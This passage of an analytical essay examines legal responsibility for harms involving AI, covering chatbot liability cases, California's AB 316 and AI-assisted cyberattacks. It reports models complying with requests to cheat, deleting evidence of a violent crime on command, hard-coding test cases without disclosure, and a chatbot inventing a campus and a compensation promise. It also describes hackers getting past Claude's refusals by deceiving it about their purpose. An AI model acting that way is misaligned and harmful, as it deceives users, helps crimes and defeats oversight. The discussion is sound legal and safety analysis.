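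Another proposal is to assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking officer should accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of her post. They compare this to a patient consenting to the risks of an operation. Danaher considers a similar arrangement for companies, in which senior managers would be responsible for their robots much as commanders are for their troops, which would give the managers a reason to be careful. But he recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines during the Second World War. Communications had broken down and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes, and many people still think the verdict was unjust.

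An agreement cannot make someone deserve blame. If the officer was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything. But she can promise to answer for the weapon, just as a company can promise to pay for the damage or a guarantor can agree to repay someone else's loan.

### A proof that some responsibility is left over

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present the gap as a mathematical theorem. They consider groups in which people and AI systems react to each other in a loop. For example, a diagnostic model advises a treatment model, a doctor reviews the treatment, and her corrections go back to the diagnostic model. For each type of outcome, they divide responsibility into shares under four rules:

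- Only those who helped to cause the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share must be more than negligible.
- The shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest result in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of responsibility in a loop of n members can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than the required 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, for example, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least 0.1 is left unassigned.

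The arithmetic is simple, and the conclusion depends mostly on the rules. One of them, that the shares must add up to 1, is already part of the definition of a division of responsibility. But responsibility is not normally a fixed amount that people have to divide. Perry and the man who hired him, for example, were each fully responsible for the murder.

The limit on foresight is even harder to accept. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The shooter can foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, but if the stranger dies, the shooter deserves far more than a sixth of the blame. Foresight is also probably less limited than the proof requires. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the limit from how little each member knows about an AI system's private reasoning, but an officer who has no idea how a weapon will choose between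 villages might still be almost certain that it will destroy one.

They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can rest on the group as a whole. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirm that the model is consistent, but do not show that it describes real organisations. The theorem also applies only when there is a loop. If Sparrow's officer launches her weapon and has no further contact with it, the model does not prevent responsibility from being assigned, however autonomous the weapon is. The result is best read as a warning against dividing blame strictly by individual foresight.

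### The crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe helps test these arguments because prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. They charged the backup driver, not Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Unpredictability is a weak excuse here, because Uber was testing the car and employed a person to watch the road in case the software made mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two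 people to one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap exists if nobody is blameworthy for a wrongful harm. A moral accountability gap exists if people cannot explain their own decisions because they relied on an opaque system, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists if a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, for example because it relies on a private company's software. An active responsibility gap exists if the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

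Tempe fits the last description best. Uber had a duty to prevent foreseeable accidents and, according to the Board's findings, did not take it seriously enough. There was no culpability gap, because the driver was plainly at fault and the company appears to have been too. The prosecutors' decision does not contradict this, since a company can be careless without giving grounds for a criminal charge. Investigators could also explain in some detail what the software had done.

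Danaher expected scapegoats to appear where nobody deserved punishment. The driver in Tempe was not an innocent scapegoat, but she was the only person convicted, although several parties probably deserved some blame. The company had left her alone with a tedious task that people are known to do badly. Her conviction may make other backup drivers more attentive, but it gives companies little reason to put a second person in the car.

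## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI did it

Sparrow and Matthias thought that a machine could become so independent that nobody is responsible for what it does. A company facing a claim for damages can try to use this idea to blame the machine. The best-known example is a dispute over less than a thousand dollars involving Air Canada's website chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the reply, in which the chatbot told customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, to apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page on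 the same website where the rule was that the airline gave no such discount after the trip.

Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week. An employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Air Canada refused to pay the difference. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

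Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, but a BBC report attributed it to Air Canada, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) repeated the report to California's senators.

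Rivers called the argument remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because the airline would then have been vicariously liable.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. He held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the reply, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt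 $20, because the fares, charges and taxes Rivers listed give damages of $670.88.

Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Rivers therefore had little evidence beyond the wrong answer. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had tested its chatbot carefully. The conversation also took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may only have been repeating text that an employee had written, in which case there was no autonomous AI to blame.

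The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence without a hearing. Higher courts do not have to follow his ruling, and they can review the tribunal's decisions, as the B.C. Supreme Court's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) illustrates. In the United States, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ruling is not binding and came from a straightforward consumer dispute. Lawyers cite it as a clear example, though it did not settle a difficult point of law.

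### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

An AI company won a Chinese case even though its chatbot had promised a user compensation. Sixth Tone reported that in June 2025 a man named Liang used a general-purpose AI app to look up a college, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the app kept repeating that the campus existed and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400), in City News Service's translation. The app corrected itself only when Liang supplied the college's own admissions information, and it advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

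He did sue, though for only 9,999 yuan, and lost. The court announced its decision on 29 December 2025, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the full judgment was still not public in February 2026, so outsiders know the court's reasoning only from its announcement and press reports.

*China's First Lawsuit over a Generative AI "Hallucination"* (*Zhejiang Legal News*, 2026) gives four reasons the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate a decision to pay. Neither common expectations nor business custom made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by whatever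 the model wrote.

The fact that a chatbot is not a legal person does not by itself settle whether a company is bound by what the chatbot says. A shop can commit itself through a printed price list, which is not a legal person either. Lee and colleagues describe a paper in which the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, argue that a court can attribute an AI system's behaviour to a company without first making the system a legal person. The Hangzhou court's other reasons fit this view better, because they concern what the company did and what Liang could reasonably believe. Under those reasons, a court could reach a different result if a company used its chatbot to quote prices or announce refunds.

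### The care that the provider owed

Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court applied liability for negligence rather than strict liability because it regarded the app as a service, not a product. Judge Davis had suggested a similar distinction in the Jeppesen case, but the Hangzhou court gave different reasons. A general-purpose app has no single use against which to test its quality, and its information is not normally highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the app will write. The court was also concerned that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

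The court then set out three duties. Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific, timely warning when a question involves someone's safety or property. They must also use standard industry methods to make the service reasonably reliable. CTILS adds that the court expected more from services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

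The company had met this standard. It displayed warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen where people typed their questions. According to a later report in *Zhejiang Legal News* (2026), one warning stated that the content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully. The company also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers.

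Liang also produced no evidence for his claim that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply to the college. The court found that the mistake had not materially affected his decision. He had noticed it and argued with the app about it.

The decision therefore reveals little about what would happen if someone believed a false answer and was harmed as a result. The CTILS article, written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, leaves open what a provider would owe if a hallucination led to death or psychological harm, especially if the user was a child or otherwise vulnerable. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, thinks it would be unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their systems generate, but he does not accept technical limits as a general excuse.

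The court's remark about foresight and control resembles Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. But the court used the remark only to choose a standard of fault, and still asked whether the company had been careful.

### When a company has to keep its chatbot's word

Both decisions treat the company, not the chatbot, as responsible for answering the claim. They differ on whether the company must pay, largely because the facts were different. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer information about the airline's own fares, and the customer spent money because of it. The app Liang used was describing a college that its maker did not run, it carried warnings to check its answers, and Liang could not show a loss. The claims also differed. Rivers awarded Moffatt compensation for false information and did not decide that the chatbot had made a binding contract, although his calculation gave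 Moffatt roughly the promised discount.

Li Peiran, a judicial assistant at a Beijing court, makes much the same distinction in *Beijing Daily*'s *Do Online Shops' Chatbot Promises Count?* (2026). He writes that a shop's official chatbot can commit the shop, whereas information from an outside company's general-purpose model does not count as the shop's promise. The reply must also be specific. "We will refund you in full if the goods arrive damaged" may become part of the contract, but "we will do our best to help" does not guarantee anything. A customer who knew, or should have known, that the reply was an obvious mistake cannot expect the shop to bear the whole cost. His article is not a ruling, but it offers a sensible way to reconcile the Hangzhou case with Moffatt's.

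*What If an AI Customer Service Promise Is Untrue?* (Qi, 2026) describes a complaint from May 2026. A man named Gong chose a used car on a dealer's app, and the dealer's official chatbot told him that the price of 28,700 yuan included the fee for transferring ownership. After he paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan to cover the transfer. Gong would have a good case under Li's test, because the answer came from the dealer's own chatbot, concerned a specific cost and did not look like a mistake. The China Consumers Association takes a similar position. It accepts that a company's chatbot cannot be liable itself, but regards the chatbot's answers as part of the company's service.

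Companies do not always accept responsibility for what their chatbots tell customers. *Beijing Review*'s *The AI service paradox* (2026) describes a chatbot that promised a customer a coupon within 24 hours. The coupon never arrived, and a human agent told the customer that "the AI's response does not count". Wu Yansong, who helped draft a Chinese national standard on AI customer service, rejects that excuse in TMTPost's *National Standard on AI Customer Service to Take Effect* and thinks companies must take responsibility.

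The standard took effect on 1 September 2026. It is only a recommendation, but Wu expects that courts may still use it as evidence of normal industry practice. *Legal Daily*'s *New Standard Sets Rules for Transfers between AI and Human Customer Service* (2026) lists requirements that are mainly about letting customers reach a human, which would have helped the man with the coupon only if the human had agreed to honour it.

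Obvious mistakes are harder to deal with. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a Reddit post from February 2026 about an AI assistant that invented an 80% discount for a customer, who then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The article argues for applying ordinary agency law, under which a business can be bound if it gives customers good reason to think that someone has authority to speak for it. Those rules would protect Moffatt, because a refund within 90 days is a plausible airline policy. They would give less protection to a customer who must have realised that no shop would offer such a discount.

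### What California's AB 316 removes

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, was concerned with more serious harms than a missed discount. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), her office quotes her on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". But the Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and they cited Air Canada as a failed attempt, so the law mainly prevents a future problem. One of its sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did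 not want to wait decades while technology companies tested the argument in court.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill. They accepted its purpose but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even when it was relevant to who had caused the harm. Senators amended the text in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was at fault.

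Suppose Matthias's robot dog, which taught itself to gallop, runs into a child in California and her parents sue the manufacturer. Under AB 316, the manufacturer cannot argue that it owes nothing because the dog acted on its own. It can still argue that the child had already broken her arm when the dog reached her, that no careful company would have expected the dog to gallop, or that the owner had ignored a warning to keep it away from small children. The parents still have to prove their claim. Lee and colleagues stress that AB 316 does not create strict liability.

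The manufacturer cannot rely on the dog's independence alone, but it can cite the way the dog learned as evidence that the accident was unforeseeable. This is harder to prove because, as with Matthias's lift, the manufacturer could have expected some kind of trouble.

AB 316 would probably not have changed the result in Hangzhou. The company mainly argued that it had warned its users, used standard methods to reduce errors and caused no proven loss. A defendant in California could still make all of these arguments.

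The law would be even less help to the bank that lent money based on false accounts. If the bank sued the developer in California, the developer could blame the fraudster, as AB 316 expressly allows, and would not need to blame its AI system.

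## Human helpers can refuse: delegation experiments and AI-run cyberattacks

A fraudster who hires an accountant needs her consent, and he takes a risk by asking. She might report him to the police, or agree to help and later give evidence against him. An AI system may spare him most of this risk, but only if it obeys dishonest requests more readily than people do.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In most of them, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one cent for every point they reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

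### Leaving the lie to the machine

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it for them. People cheated more when they could give less explicit instructions.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Specify which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
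| A program that learned from examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less like lying. People who turn a dial towards profit can cheat without spelling out a lie, whereas those who tell a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one must know they are asking for one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell when people had to specify every false number, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers also counted as dishonest anyone who chose a dial setting between accuracy and profit, though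 some of these people may have thought it a reasonable compromise.

The person who turned the dial has no real excuse. The rolls had already happened, so the program could raise his pay only by misreporting them. He is much like an accountant who deliberately never opens the bank statements. His guilt may be harder to prove because he never explicitly asked for a lie. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

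### Asking a person and asking a model

In the next experiments, the researchers compared human helpers with language models. They asked 390 people to write short instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. By their own account, the participants requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear sign that they requested more of it from the chatbot.

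The researchers then gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and later to three newer models. The human helpers could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. The researchers also ran parallel experiments with a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross.

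People refused far more often than the models did. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, human helpers fully complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, while the models complied about 95% of the time on the die task and 60% on the tax task. The wording of the instructions did not explain the difference, because when the researchers swapped them, the models still cheated on those written for people, and many people still refused those written for machines.

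Nobody in these experiments could go to prison or lose a licence, so the people who refused did not do so out of fear of either. An accountant has more to lose and might refuse more often. But the researchers assigned the helpers, whereas a fraudster looks for a crooked accountant. In another experiment, participants who could see helpers' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest helpers, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

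Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity made GPT-4 refuse most requests to cheat with the die, but the three newer models still mostly complied. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A user who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, and the company that offers the service could add it automatically only for the forms of cheating it had thought of.

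### What newer models refuse

All four models are now old, and the newest came out in December 2024. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models on a much more serious request. In the scenario, an AI agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the federal authorities. He goes to meet the chief executive, then writes to a colleague that he is bleeding and trapped in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee permanently, and orders it to delete the man's messages.

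Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. In 105 of the 160 runs, the model deleted at least some of the evidence, and in 85 of those it acknowledged the fraud or the violence in its written reasoning. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their runs. The other four, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never obeyed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time, as one would hope a human colleague would.

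This was a single invented scenario, and its instructions told the agent to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. Rivasseau did not test how many people would have obeyed, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat in the die-roll experiments, refused all ten times to hide a violent crime. A model's willingness to tell a petty lie is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when somebody's life is at stake.

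A model that refuses to conceal a crime may still cheat when nobody has asked it to. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of 44 model versions on programming tasks in which they could cheat by writing a special case into the code. They cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts. GPT-5.2 cheated in all 60 attempts and never disclosed the conflict with the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, cheated in 70% of attempts, but Claude Opus 5, released two months later, did so in fewer than 2%. The three Claude models from September and October 2026 never cheated.

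These tests did not involve a dishonest user, so they do not show how the newest models would respond to a fraudster. But such a large change within two months suggests that developers have considerable influence over their models' honesty. That makes it harder for developers to claim that they cannot control a model's misconduct.

### An espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which an AI system did work that would once have needed a team of specialists. In mid-September 2025, the company detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored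 the group.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from investigating a target to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to keep. In one stage that Anthropic gives as an example, the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

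How much of the work humans did is a poor measure of how much they are to blame. Like the man who hired James Perry, the hackers chose the goal. They also authorised the intrusions, so they would be just as guilty if the model had done 99% of the work.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests. The hackers got around this by deceiving it about who they were and why they wanted the work done, and by hiding the overall plan from it. In that respect, the model resembled an honest accountant who signs false accounts because a fraudster showed her forged bank statements. Hackers can deceive human specialists too, but it would probably have been hard to deceive a whole team throughout a long campaign, since its members could have compared what they had been told.

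Anthropic did some of what a human helper might have done. After noticing the suspicious activity, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A ban prevents further misuse through that account, but it does not punish anyone, and a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over for trial. Anthropic could intervene only because it hosted the model the hackers were using. If they had run an openly available model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed.

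### Doubts about the 90%

Several experts doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She finds the 90% figure hard to believe, partly because people had to correct the model's mistakes. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks much of the account is plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thinks the attacks themselves were trivial but that the extent to which the AI coordinated them was new.

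Others suspected that Anthropic's announcement was a sales pitch. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing the digital traces that attackers leave behind. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports a similar complaint that defenders had learned nothing they could use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

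The complaint about evidence is fair. Without the traces, outsiders cannot check the estimate, and it isn't obvious how to measure a percentage of a hacking campaign. Anthropic also has an interest in making its models look capable. But it volunteered unflattering details, including that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and that most of the intrusions failed. The sceptics mostly dispute how much the AI did unsupervised, and few deny that it did a lot. Their version makes blame easier to assign, since it gives the human operators a larger part.

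A year later, such attacks were no longer unusual. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined security-testing tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that these systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

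### Was the help available anyway?

In many cases of misuse, developers can argue that the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere, and findings like these support that defence. The hackers in Anthropic's case relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and Mitrokotsa thinks ordinary automation could have saved them a similar amount of effort. The NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

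The defence is strongest when the AI system supplies a fact that anyone can look up, and weaker when it does the work. With a textbook, the fraudster would still have to work out his own figures, whereas an AI system gives him the finished accounts. In the espionage case, the tools were free, but Anthropic believes that the work would have taken a human team a vast amount of time. According to Martin, the NCSC itself described the new tools as "an uplift in capability", even though each attack used known weaknesses. If attacks take little enough effort, criminals can target organisations that were not worth the trouble before.

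The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects that, in the longer term, AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want. The agency's view of AI's capabilities is changing quickly, though. Shortly after its November findings, it published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Nothing novel" may therefore describe the autumn's attacks well without being a good forecast of later ones.

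The fairest test of the defence would be to give beginners the same task, some with an AI system and others with only a search engine, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. Time matters because someone who needs three weeks may give up before finishing. The espionage campaign cannot replace such a trial, because the hackers were well-resourced professionals and nobody knows how they would have done without Claude. Nor does it demonstrate Anthropic's prediction that less experienced groups can now carry out attacks on this scale.

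Even a convincing result would not help every defendant. A locksmith who deliberately helps a burglar cannot excuse himself by saying that another locksmith would have done the same. The defence matters more for a developer that intended no crime and is sued for negligence, because the victim then has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. If the fraudster would have produced equally convincing accounts with a textbook, the bank would have lost its money anyway.

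Developers can also excuse themselves by pointing to other developers' models. Twelve of the 16 models that Rivasseau tested usually or often obeyed, so a criminal who meets a refusal can try another model. This is much safer for him than trying another accountant, because each accountant he asks could testify against him, while an AI system leaves only records that a company may never read, or none if he runs the model himself. A developer that trains its models to refuse may therefore achieve little on its own. But if every developer relied on that excuse, none would have a reason to train its models to refuse.

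### Building helpers that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose making refusal a legal requirement. They are mainly concerned with future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that such an agent should be loyal to the person it works for only within the limits of the law. At least in high-stakes settings, they want the law to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, and they think the agents should strictly obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. They would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves.

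O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without such limits "AI henchmen", and worry most about governments that employ them. A leader who wants to do something illegal normally needs officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. A government staffed largely by AI henchmen would lose that protection. The threat of lawsuits would not fully replace it, because officials and the state often have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues want a safeguard that works before the harm happens, though they do not object to making developers, deployers or users pay for the harm their agents do.

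O'Keefe and colleagues take the law on human agents as their model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes their argument that this law developed on the assumption that agents must obey the law themselves, whatever their employer wants. Without that assumption, employers could profit by getting someone else to do the damage. In their view, language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as earlier writers on law-abiding computers imagined they would. In hard cases, a future AI agent could consult a lawyer.

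One objection, raised in a discussion of the earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, is that the proposal is redundant because an AI that did what humans wanted would obey any law that was obviously worth obeying. That depends on which humans it listens to. In a case of misuse, the user is the wrongdoer, and an AI that faithfully served his wishes would help him do wrong. Another worry is that AI cannot obey every law, to which a reply in the same discussion is that the proposal only requires it to follow a defined set of rules.

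*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. An action that is harmless when one person does it may do damage when vast numbers of AI agents do it quickly. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get round rules against manipulating financial markets. One possible solution is to train AI systems to accept the law as a standard for their own behaviour and respect its purpose, rather than just look for ways to avoid penalties. It is uncertain whether training can achieve this.

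*The Law-Following AI Framework* also examines whether the proposal is technically feasible. Claude's training did not stop the hackers from using it, and most of the warnings that Köbis and colleagues tried failed with most of their models. Recent Claude models are more encouraging, though not cheating in programming tests is only a small part of obeying the law. Better training may not be enough, because whether an action is legal often depends on facts that the system cannot check, such as whether the owner of a computer network has agreed to a security test. An AI that always obeyed the law as it understood the situation could still be tricked into helping someone break it.

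The proposal is therefore more persuasive for governments than for ordinary crime. A criminal can switch to a model that nobody has trained to refuse, but a legislature can forbid officials from using one. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before entrusting them with power. Human officials have never had to pass such a test, but they know that a court may judge their actions.

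### When the AI hires the people

AI agents can also delegate tasks to people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers what happens if an AI agent plans a crime and hires people for the physical work. Freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork already let customers hire strangers online, and an AI agent with its user's login and credit card can do the same. Another site, RentAHuman, lets AI agents advertise jobs directly. In February 2026, one agent advertised there for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of Soho House Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

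Suppose a user asks an AI agent to help him rob a bank, and the agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it to a certain address. Both jobs are legal, and the agent hides the robbery from both people. They could refuse, but they have no reason to. In the espionage case, people used the same tactic on an AI system.

English law has long treated a helper who unknowingly carries out another person's crime as an innocent agent, and the person behind the crime as the offender. In *Saunders & Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the father, but not the mother, of murder. In the bank robbery, the user meant to commit the crime and would be guilty however many people and programs stood between him and the bank. The driver would be innocent unless he knew about the plan, or suspected it and deliberately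 avoided asking.

The rule works less well if no human intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to set up the company and organise its meetings. When the user checks weeks later, he is shocked. Krook argues that nobody may be criminally liable, because the user and the developer did not intend the scheme, the hired people may not have understood it, and the law does not treat an AI agent as capable of a crime.

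This conclusion clears the user and the developer too quickly. Neither intended a pyramid scheme, but a user who gives an AI agent his credit card and an unlimited goal, then ignores it for weeks, may have been careless or even reckless, like the driver with epilepsy who took his car out anyway. If he keeps the money after he finds out, he can no longer plead ignorance. Developers can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee an agent cheating to reach its goal, since testers have documented such behaviour in many models. Carelessness isn't enough for every criminal charge, but the victims may still be able to sue.

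Krook's proposals to close the gap include new offences for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and strict liability for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge. Strict liability seems harsh for the workers. Like the backup driver in Tempe, they would be the easiest people to find, and they may know less about the plan than anyone else involved. The user is a better target, and payments can help to identify him, because an AI agent has to pay the people it hires, often with its user's card. However, RentAHuman's reliance on cryptocurrencies could make some users harder to trace.

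## Two mass shootings and the comparison with a human adviser

A person who helps to plan a murder can go to prison for it, even if they never touch a weapon. In April 2026, Florida prosecutors began to investigate whether OpenAI could be guilty of a crime because its chatbot, ChatGPT, had answered a gunman's questions. That same month, families in British Columbia sued OpenAI over another shooting, arguing that the company should have told the police about a user it had already banned.

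### A murder charge that ChatGPT cannot face

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and intended to seek the death penalty, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026).

A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors had read the gunman's chats. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. According to Uthmeier, the chatbot had advised the gunman about weapons and the campus.

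Uthmeier relied on Florida's law on principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that another person then commits or attempts can be as guilty as that person. His summary of the law leaves out the requirement, in Florida's standard jury instructions, that the helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done".

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. She also said the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative. A willing accomplice could not use the public availability of the answers as a defence. Her claim that ChatGPT did not encourage anything illegal matters more, because encouragement is evidence of intent.

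### Three human advisers

We can test Uthmeier's claim by putting a person in the chatbot's place. Suppose the gunman had sent his questions to a retired firearms instructor who lives near the campus and answers strangers' questions for a small fee.

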